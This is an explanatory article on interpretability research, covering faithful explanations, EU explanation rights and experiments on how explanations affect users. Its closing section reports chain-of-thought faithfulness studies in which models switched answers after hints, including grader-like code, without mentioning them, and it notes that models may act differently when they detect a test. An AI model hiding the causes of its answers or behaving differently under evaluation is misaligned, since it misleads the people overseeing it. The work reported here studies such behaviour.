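# Interpretability Research: Explaining Why AI Systems Produce Their Outputs

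## What it means to explain an AI system's output

Interpretability research is the study of what AI systems have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. It deals mainly with neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that an automatic training procedure has adjusted. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as the field survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it. A bank that scores credit with hand-written rules can look up the rule that turned an applicant down. If the bank uses a neural network instead, nobody has written such a rule, so someone has to find the reason by experiment.

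### How a language model produces an output

Much current research concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, commonly several dozen. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" stands for. A feed-forward step then processes the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received.

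The numbers that govern these steps are the weights. Training fixes them, and they stay the same whatever the input. The numbers that the layers compute along the way are the activations, which differ from one input to the next. After the last layer the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the model, which returns a probability distribution over possible next tokens, from the system around it, which picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The system usually picks with some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. An explanation therefore often has to account for a probability rather than a particular word.

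Anyone who holds the weights can inspect every number in a model's computation. Researchers can also repeat a run exactly and alter any value at any point, which no biologist can do with a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that every output therefore has a complete "straightforward explanation", the full trace of the arithmetic, which amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output. The trace is nearly useless, because for a large model it contains billions of unlabeled multiplications. They describe the problem using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. People know essentially everything about a network's implementation (which numbers get multiplied, on which chips), but little about its algorithm (which steps it follows, using what information) or about the level above that, which covers what task the algorithm solves and why its strategy works.

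Labelling each number separately does not explain much either. A single neuron, a unit whose activation is one number, often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, a property researchers call polysemanticity. Its activation might be high for tax law in one text and for birdsong in another. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation, usually across many neurons, that they take to represent one concept. They cannot observe features directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit first and test for afterwards.

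### Three questions inside one "why"

In an invented example, a lender gives a language model the text of each loan application and has it answer "approve" or "refuse". One applicant has a modest income, missed a card payment four years ago and lives in a poor district. The model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.80, the lender turns her down, and she asks why.

The applicant may want to know what in her application mattered, and a researcher can find out by editing the form. Without the missed payment, the probability of refusal is 0.79, and with a postcode from across town, it drops to 0.30. So the postcode mattered a good deal and the missed payment hardly at all. Input attribution methods score each part of an input for its influence on the output. Barez and colleagues point out that these methods identify which inputs matter, but not the computation that links those inputs to the output.

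The lender's engineer would ask about that computation. The postcode could lead to a refusal in several ways. The activations might contain an estimate of local house prices, an estimate of the applicant's ethnicity, or only an association between that string of characters and the word "refuse". All of these could give the same 0.30 when somebody swaps the postcode, but they need different repairs. If the model is inferring ethnicity, deleting the postcode field may only lead it to use her surname instead.

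Another question is why the network contains such a route. Perhaps the lender trained the model further on twenty years of its own decisions, and its staff had rejected nearly everyone from that district. Researchers use training-data attribution to estimate which training examples made the difference, in effect whether the model would still refuse her if it had been trained without those decisions. Barez and colleagues observe that these methods attribute the behaviour entirely to the data and leave out the internal computation.

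An AI system can refuse someone's application because of their postcode, because the network inferred their ethnicity, and because staff used to reject their neighbours. All three explanations can be true of the same refusal, but some of these causes are more direct than others, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

### Cause

Interpretability researchers often use interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this account, X is a cause of Y if changing X while holding everything else fixed would change Y. A change in the probability of Y is enough, which suits language models. X can be a line of the application, an activation in the twentieth layer or a batch of training examples, so the definition covers all three meanings of the applicant's "why".

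The definition separates causes from mere correlates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the example of ice cream sales, which are higher on days with shark attacks. Hot weather causes both, so a reported attack predicts good sales, but preventing attacks would not reduce sales. Similarly, a lender's model might refuse most applicants from one district because it responds only to income, and incomes there are low. The postcode would then predict refusals without causing them. Changing an applicant's postcode while keeping their income the same would show this more clearly than any amount of further record-keeping.

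Varying one factor with the rest held fixed at their actual values can miss real causes. Suppose an applicant has both a tiny income and a recent bankruptcy, and either would be enough for a refusal. Correcting either one alone doesn't change the decision, so a tester could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Woodward's full definition avoids this by allowing the tester to hold the other factors at values they did not actually have, for example, by setting the bankruptcy to "none" and then varying the income. A single null result is therefore weak evidence that a factor played no part.

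### Faithful explanations, plausible explanations, and the evidence for each

The lender's letter might give the applicant's payment history as the reason for the refusal. That explanation is plausible, because human loan officers often refuse people for missed payments. But a faithful explanation names what actually caused the output, and removing the missed payment changed the probability by only 0.01, so this explanation is not faithful. An explanation can be both plausible and faithful, but nobody can tell from its wording whether it is faithful.

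Convincing explanations can mislead researchers as well as applicants. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites several cases in which explanations of network internals looked convincing at first but turned out to be incomplete or to correspond to nothing in the model. In one case, two groups studying the same algorithmic task gave explanations of the same model that both appeared valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms.

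Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for how closely an explanation must match a model. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter: for inputs from a stated range, the intermediate values that the explanation gives for each layer must closely match the model's activations at that layer. An explanation based on house prices and one based on ethnicity could predict all of the lender's decisions equally well, but at least one would be wrong about the model's intermediate steps. The range matters because an explanation that holds for loan applications may fail for mortgages.

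Evidence for an explanation can be black-box or white-box. Black-box evidence uses only inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out before its answer (its chain of thought). White-box evidence comes from the model's activations or weights. The main argument for using white-box evidence, given by Barez and colleagues, is that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. Tests on a finite set of inputs cannot establish which of these a model relies on. However, such tests are fast and cheap, and people outside the company that built a model can often access only its inputs and outputs.

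Whether a method is white-box is separate from whether it is causal. Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier on the activations of the lender's model and finds that it can recover applicants' ethnicity. This shows that the activations contain the information, but only an intervention can determine whether the model uses it. The postcode swap was a valid causal experiment without examining the model's internals, though it could not reveal the steps between input and output.

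### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

Explaining an output is scientific work only if others can test the explanation and show that it is wrong. If the model's guess at an applicant's ethnicity drives its refusals, then changing that guess inside the network, while leaving the application unchanged, should change the probability of "refuse". If the probability does not change, and no backup route in the network accounts for this, the explanation is false, however plausible it sounds. Researchers have not always held their explanations to this standard. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility instead of testing them, and they cite a growing demand for claims that others can reproduce and refute.

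Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition under which research counts as mechanistic interpretability only if the explanations it seeks for a neural network meet four conditions. They must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

"Model-level" means the explanation concerns the network and its probabilities, not the system around it. If the lender's software refused somebody because it happened to draw the less likely word, the network's internals do not explain the draw. "Ontic" means the explanation refers to things that exist. "The pen fell because the aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" describes a coherent chain of causes and effects, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. An explanation that appeals to the model's "caution" is ontic only if something in the network corresponds to that word. "Falsifiable" means the explanation yields predictions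 that could fail.

"Causal-mechanistic" is the most demanding of the four terms because it requires a step-by-step chain from cause to effect without gaps. One explanation that qualifies is that a heated metal rod lengthens because its atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit further apart on average. The law that metals expand when heated is true but does not qualify, and neither do statements of purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives an example from language models. Shown the sequence ABABA, a model can predict B using induction heads, parts of the attention step that work together to find an earlier A and look at what followed it. This well-known finding covers only part of the chain. A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier B to the prediction.

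The definition excludes many methods that people find useful. Reading a model's chain of thought, for example, falls outside it because that studies the system rather than the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not regard this exclusion as a criticism of a method. They also acknowledge that people deal with systems, and that a system that calls a model many times, or combines several models, may behave in ways that no explanation of a single next-token distribution captures. The definition also rests on a larger assumption, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand what matters in a network's computation if the explanations are good enough. They offer no argument that this is true. If some networks rely on concepts that cannot be expressed in human terms, there may be an unbroken causal chain that no person could follow.

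More than one explanation can meet all four conditions, so *Evaluating Explanations* adds a set of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation likelier to be true. Several of them have formulas. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation E assigns to the data x already in hand, P(x|E), and fruitfulness is the same quantity for data that arrive later. Precision rewards explanations that make narrow, risky predictions. Co-explanation measures how much better E accounts for the observations together than one by one, log[P(x|E) / ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ|E)], and unification is its expected value over the data that might have turned up. Consistency, simplicity and an appeal to general laws also count. The most interesting virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that good explanations are hard to vary. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, E is hard to vary if it sits at a local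 maximum of

log P(x|E) − k(E)

where k measures complexity. No small edit to such an explanation buys more fit than it costs in added complexity. "The model refuses people whose ethnicity it guesses to be X, except dentists, and except anyone who mentions a cat" fails the test if each exception is there to rescue the theory from one awkward case.

They rate simplicity, hardness to vary and fruitfulness as the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. They compare four families of methods and find that these often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general principles. The formulas look more exact than the framework is, because simplicity can be measured in several ways (by the number of entities, the length of the description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it), and these measures can rank the same two explanations differently.

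*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) supports the search for mechanisms but calls the usual contrast between inner mechanism and outward behaviour "at best, misleading". Researchers have to notice and describe a behaviour before they can look for its mechanism. Behaviour then helps them narrow the candidates, especially in edge cases and breakdowns. For example, if the lender's model has only a bare association with one postcode, a typing error in the postcode should remove the effect, and if it guesses at ethnicity, changing the surname should affect the output. Most experiments on a network's internals also end with a check of its output. This seems right as a point about method. It doesn't refute the argument that identical behaviour can come from different computations, but it removes any reason to treat behavioural work as lesser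 science.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a trained network contains a single idealised explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", and that researchers can have grounds for thinking they have come near it. They argue that if an account correctly predicted the activations at every layer and held up under interventions, it would be a miraculous coincidence for it to be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues' other objection is more fundamental, because they doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists find mechanisms in organs, cells and molecules, and no one level is more real than the others. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of features, yield finer or coarser features depending on the researcher's settings, with no principled way to choose among them. The two sides are closer than they look, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede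 that the best explanation depends on how much precision somebody needs and what they want to use it for. Two accounts at different levels of detail can both be faithful, but not if they predict different results for the same intervention.

### From explainable AI to "mechanistic interpretability"

In the 1970s, the medical program MYCIN could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Trained networks could not produce such a list, but researchers began studying their inner workings early. Barez and colleagues trace this effort to work in the 1980s by Geoffrey Hinton, who showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units. The term "explainable artificial intelligence" became common much later. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science database for the term and found one publication a year from 2004 to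 2006, two in 2017 and 22 in 2018, with rapid growth after that. They use "explainability" for why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside, but many authors treat the words as synonyms. For image classifiers, which then dominated machine learning, the standard tool was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the result.

By the end of the 2010s researchers were beginning to doubt saliency maps, partly because some turned out to be insensitive to the parameters of the model they were supposed to explain. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his own work from them. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term's first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that he and other OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021 on how the neurons of image models work together through their weights.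 Several of them moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models, and in 2021 they defined their aim as reverse engineering a network's computations, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Other researchers had been analysing language models since about 2016 and had held their own popular workshop since 2018. Some of them complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses of the term: research that establishes causal mechanisms, any research that looks at a model's internals, any work by the community around Olah's research, and interpretability research in general. Since 2025 some of the groups that popularised the term have changed their aims.

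## Why explanations are wanted: trust, oversight, law, and experiments with users

Developers release most AI models without anyone having explained how they work. They measure how often a model's outputs are right and release it if the rate is high enough. Anyone who also wants an explanation has to show what it would add beyond this measure of accuracy.

### What testing leaves open

A model can make accurate predictions for a reason that stops holding once people act on them. Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) discusses an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who compared models that estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The most accurate was a neural network, but it gave patients with asthma a lower risk than the general population. The low scores matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic pneumonia patients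 straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the scores to decide who needed intensive care would have kept these patients out of it, though their risk of dying is high without it. An accuracy test on past records would not have exposed the problem. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read, because they could find the weight on asthma and correct it.

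A test record supports only a limited conclusion. If a model's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. So 3,000 clean tests rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above one in a thousand. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could still fail nearly a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what users will ask, which is hard to ensure when users can enter any text. And a language model may behave differently when it classifies a situation as a test, which would make its test record a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

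An explanation helps people predict how a model will behave in cases that nobody has tested. If the lender's engineer finds that the model infers ethnicity from postcodes and surnames, she can predict trouble with applicants from a district that the lender has never served, and test those cases first. The explanation itself needs testing too, but it is very useful for choosing what to test when she can check only a few thousand cases out of billions.

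The refused applicant needs an explanation of her own case, because even proof that the lender's model is right about 95% of applicants wouldn't tell her whether she is among the other 5%. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot find out why a decision went against them cannot challenge it, even if it was mistaken or discriminatory. The applicant has to know which facts counted before she can correct an error in her file or complain that the lender used her postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could leave her worse off than no explanation, since she might spend two years repairing a payment history that had almost no effect on the decision.

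### The case for measured reliability

London thinks that people who demand explanations from medical AI often hold it to a standard that medicine does not meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. A good trial can establish that a treatment works even when no theory explains it. Clinicians also adjust treatments for a patient's age, sex or other illnesses in ways that go beyond the trial evidence, relying on associations that they often cannot spell out. London thinks knowledge of disease is too patchy for medicine to work any other way.

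Acting on mistaken theories has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed, plausibly, that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took high doses of beta-carotene and retinol had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. If a hospital picks a less accurate model because its staff can follow the reasoning, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the more accurate model would have avoided. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show benefits that offset the lost accuracy.

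London would instead treat a model much as regulators treat a drug. They would approve it for specific tasks on which researchers have measured its accuracy with several datasets, then compare it with ordinary care in prospective trials that track patient outcomes. Hospitals would keep auditing it as their practice changed. On this view, the pneumonia network was not biased, because it correctly predicted who dies under current care, which is what its data could show. The mistake would be using it to predict who would die without intensive care. London adds that a readable model may encourage this mistake, because someone who sees a link between asthma and survival may think it is causal.

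He also doubts that the word "interpretable" describes a property worth making sacrifices for. If it means that people can make sense of a decision after the fact, doctors and neural networks are both interpretable, since people can usually rationalise a single decision in many ways. If it means that a person could step through every calculation, most human decisions are not interpretable, and neither are rule-based systems once they are large enough.

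London's argument is strongest for a system with one job, such as checking retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, because a trial can cover nearly everything the system will do. His own conditions rule out many uses of language models. A general chatbot has no list of approved tasks, and its developer may replace it before a prospective trial could finish. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. Unlike a drug, an AI system may act differently because it is being tested. Pharmacologists also remain interested in a drug's mechanism after they know it works, because they use the mechanism to predict which other drugs will interact with it.

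A patient and her doctor want the same thing from a diagnosis, so the patient has good reason to favour the most accurate model, but a loan applicant and a lender have different interests. A model could predict defaults very well and still treat the applicant unlawfully, and accuracy figures would not reveal it.

In medicine, the dispute over explanations depends partly on how much the AI does by itself. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but no equally good case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. When a clinician makes the final decision, a prediction benefits patients only through what she does with it, so a somewhat less accurate model could save more lives if its explanations helped her catch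 its errors. Researchers have run experiments to test this claim.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shares London's suspicion of explanations added afterwards, but in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) she argues that courts, hospitals and banks should use models whose reasoning a person can follow directly. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A short list of rules predicts this about as accurately. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. A defendant can check these rules against his own file, and a judge can object to them.

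Her main objection to explaining a black box is that the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it fully matched the model's computation, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%, and readers cannot tell which group their own case belongs to.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), by Rudin and David Carlson, traces the problem to the field's history. Machine learning developed through low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a single error does little harm. People then applied the same habits to decisions where one false positive may be too many, and most never tried to build a readable model. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with another company's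 proprietary model, which reported good air in places where the smoke was dangerous. This example supports Rudin less than it might seem to, because comparing the model's figures with the agency's, the sort of check London recommends, would have exposed the error without any explanation.

London assumes that hospitals will often have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, whereas Rudin doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. This is a disagreement about fact, and the answer probably depends on the data. Rudin's position is strong for tables with meaningful columns, such as income, debts and missed payments, and the lender in the invented example had no good reason to give its application forms to a language model. She also describes readable models for computer vision, but nobody has built one that can hold a conversation or write software as language models do.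 People who want those abilities have to explain an opaque model or do without an explanation.

Her argument that explanations must be wrong holds only for explanations that stand in for the whole model, though she applies it more widely. The result of the postcode swap does not stand in for the model, so it can be exactly true. A readable model also leaves some questions unanswered. If the lender used a simple scorecard with a heavy penalty for one district, anyone could see the penalty but would still have to study the training data to learn where it came from.

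### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to some explanation of automated decisions about them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit standing as too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer meaningful information, and the customer then tried to enforce that ruling.

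According to the CJEU, the explanation must enable the person to understand the automated decision and to challenge it. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Sending the algorithm or describing every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the requirement by telling the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

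The right covers more than the phrase "automated decision" might suggest. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, cites an earlier CJEU ruling, from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A lender therefore cannot avoid the rule simply by having an employee confirm whatever the score suggests.

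Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, except critical infrastructure. It includes decisions that a human made with substantial help from a machine. However, the right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it is therefore likely to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

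It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the amendment did not postpone it, and as written it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

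A second provision may weaken the right for longer. If a high-risk system was already on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to its operators only if someone significantly changes its design after that date, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this means a private lender that keeps its 2026 model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though a court could disagree. The GDPR right does not depend on these dates, but the EU is considering changes to the GDPR too. In August, Jade Kowalski reported in *AI Act: enforced, delayed, and amended* (2026) that the European Parliament was still examining that proposal.

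Neither law requires a full causal explanation. The GDPR comes closer, because a company must describe what it actually did. If the lender blames the missed payment, it misstates the principles it applied, however clear its letter is. But the Court only requires the lender to say truthfully how the applicant's own data affected the decision, and rerunning the application with a different postcode would probably show that. The ruling doesn't oblige the lender to find out how the network got from the postcode to the refusal. Article 86 is looser still, because "the main elements of the decision" could mean either whatever caused the model's output or the grounds that a loan officer wrote down after reading it. Under the second reading, an organisation might comply by giving an explanation that is clear and sincere but wrong about the model.

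### More trust or better-placed trust

People rely on a model well when they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. An explanation that merely increases trust makes them more likely to follow both. Their trust is better placed when the gap widens between the probability that they follow correct advice and the probability that they follow wrong advice.

Average accuracy can hide the difference. If the question has two possible answers and the model is right in a fraction a of cases, her own accuracy is

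a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and explanations make a user 10 percentage points more likely to accept its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Her overall accuracy gains nine points from the cases the model gets right and loses one from the cases it gets wrong, a net gain of eight. Yet she is no better at spotting the model's mistakes, and she accepts more of them. The more accurate the model, the more an explanation that only persuades will raise her accuracy.

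Some experiments cannot show whether explanations help people judge an AI system's advice or only make them trust it more. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations led participants to more accurate decisions, but the researchers showed them only cases where the advice was correct, so any increase in trust would count as an improvement. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications.

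Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), tested both conditions. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients unaided, which set a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, and six with predictions from an AI model. Some of these predictions came from a standard model and others from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations alongside the predictions, and 231 to see the predictions alone. The outcome was the share of correct diagnoses, which changed from the baseline as follows,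 in percentage points:

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it. Explanations reduced that loss by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the result is compatible with no benefit or a moderate one. Even a 7.2-point improvement would not have restored the accuracy clinicians had without any AI.

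The explanations were not misleading, either. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, published by the researchers' university, the University of Michigan, says the explanations highlighted irrelevant information that the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction, but most of the damage from the biased models remained. One possible reason is that a highlighted patch on an X-ray shows which part of the image the model used, but not how that part affected the prediction. Whatever the reason, a faithful explanation may do little to help the person who receives it.

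Other work on medical images has found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans under three successive conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map added to the prediction. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant. In another experiment in the same review, 118 people without medical expertise each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to classify it differently, reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction than the others. These ratings measure how people felt, and people can trust a model more without knowing any better when to rely on it.

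Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which is easier to follow than a heatmap and may be harder to doubt. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with a language model's help. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it cited sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. The effect of inconsistencies is a problem for developers, because a model trained to write smoother explanations would give users fewer such warnings.

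In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, also from 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read a language model's answers to test questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants generally overestimated, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. The model's default explanations left out information about its uncertainty that was available in the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by those probabilities, participants' estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

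## What models say about their own reasons

Asking a language model why it gave an answer is quick, but its explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. If the lender's engineer asks her model why it refused the applicant, it will write a clear reply, perhaps about the missed card payment. But it writes that reply by predicting tokens, as it does all its text, and its training data contain many reasons that loan officers have given for refusals. It could write a sensible reply without any information about the computation behind this refusal, just as a model can describe the school method of addition after its network has reached the sum another way. Researchers therefore have to check a model's account of itself against something they know independently.

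Chain of thought looks like better evidence than an explanation written after the answer, because it can affect the answer. The model writes it first, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they reply, and many researchers treat this text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against doing so. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. These included 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems.

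### The hint experiment

Researchers can test written reasoning by introducing a known influence on a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of the conclusions people have drawn from such work, they compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the model's final answers, but the chains of thought did not mention it, so someone who read only the reasoning would not have learned about it. The feature may have affected the answer directly or by influencing which arguments the model wrote down.

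*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reasoning models by inserting small hints into the prompt, as Amii's *Unreliable narrators*, from a Canadian AI institute, describes. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say C. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)." They keep only the runs in which the model switches to A, because in those runs the hint probably made the difference. Then they read the chains of thought and calculate

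score = (runs that switch to A and mention the hint) / (all runs that switch to A)

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* summarises the finding that models switched to the hinted option significantly more often than to the others, but often did not mention the hint.

How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model acknowledged the hint 60% of the time when it was an expert's opinion and 0% of the time when it was code that appeared to grade the answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports these figures in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), its re-examination of the experiment. METR found that the scores were sensitive to small changes in how it presented the hints, so the gap may reflect the prompts more than a tendency to conceal cheating.

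Guessing also distorts the score. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, without hints, on 198 difficult science questions with four options each. The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those, about 31%, correctly the second time. In Anthropic's test of this model, the hints pointed to the correct answer, so these spontaneous corrections would have looked like uses of a hint. Suppose the model corrects 60% of the questions it had missed when given a hint, and would have corrected 31% without one. About half of the switches would then have happened anyway, and a model that always acknowledged the hints it used would score only about 48%. In later work, Anthropic corrected for guessing but assumed that the model guesses evenly among all the options. As METR points out, a model that has ruled out two of the four will pick the hinted answer half the time.

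*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, which is that a chain of thought that leaves out the hint is incomplete but not necessarily false. Calling every omission unfaithful assumes that a network's computation could be written out as a neat series of steps, and there is little reason to think so. This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it would not help the loan applicant much. If her income and missed payment each had a slight influence but her postcode decided the outcome, a chain of thought that discusses only the first two misleads her even though it contains no false statement.

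The experiment has become harder to run because newer models often ignore the hints. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used them "substantially less frequently", and in some settings hardly at all, which made Anthropic's existing tests less informative. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this conclusion. But when a model uses fewer hints, guessing accounts for a larger share of its switched answers, so correcting for guessing matters more than it did for older models.

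### Tasks that need written steps

The clues that METR copied from Anthropic's tests were all easy. A model can take in "the answer is A" in a single forward pass (one run through its layers) and gains nothing by writing about it. METR wanted to know what happens when a model has to work out the clue in text before it can use it.

METR first replaced the multiple-choice questions with 199 hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, so that models could not easily guess them. For each model, it kept only the problems the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then got one right with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one of the harder ones, a note attached to a software change gives the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

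To measure how much a clue depended on written reasoning, METR showed the model variations of the clue without the mathematics problem and told it to give the clue's answer immediately. METR called the clue trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and classified it as requiring chain of thought if the model was right at most 1% of the time. METR then gave the clues together with the problems to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, and had OpenAI's o3 model judge their reasoning.

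In 21,272 runs with clues that required chain of thought, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Even those three are doubtful, because the model may have solved the problem without the clue.

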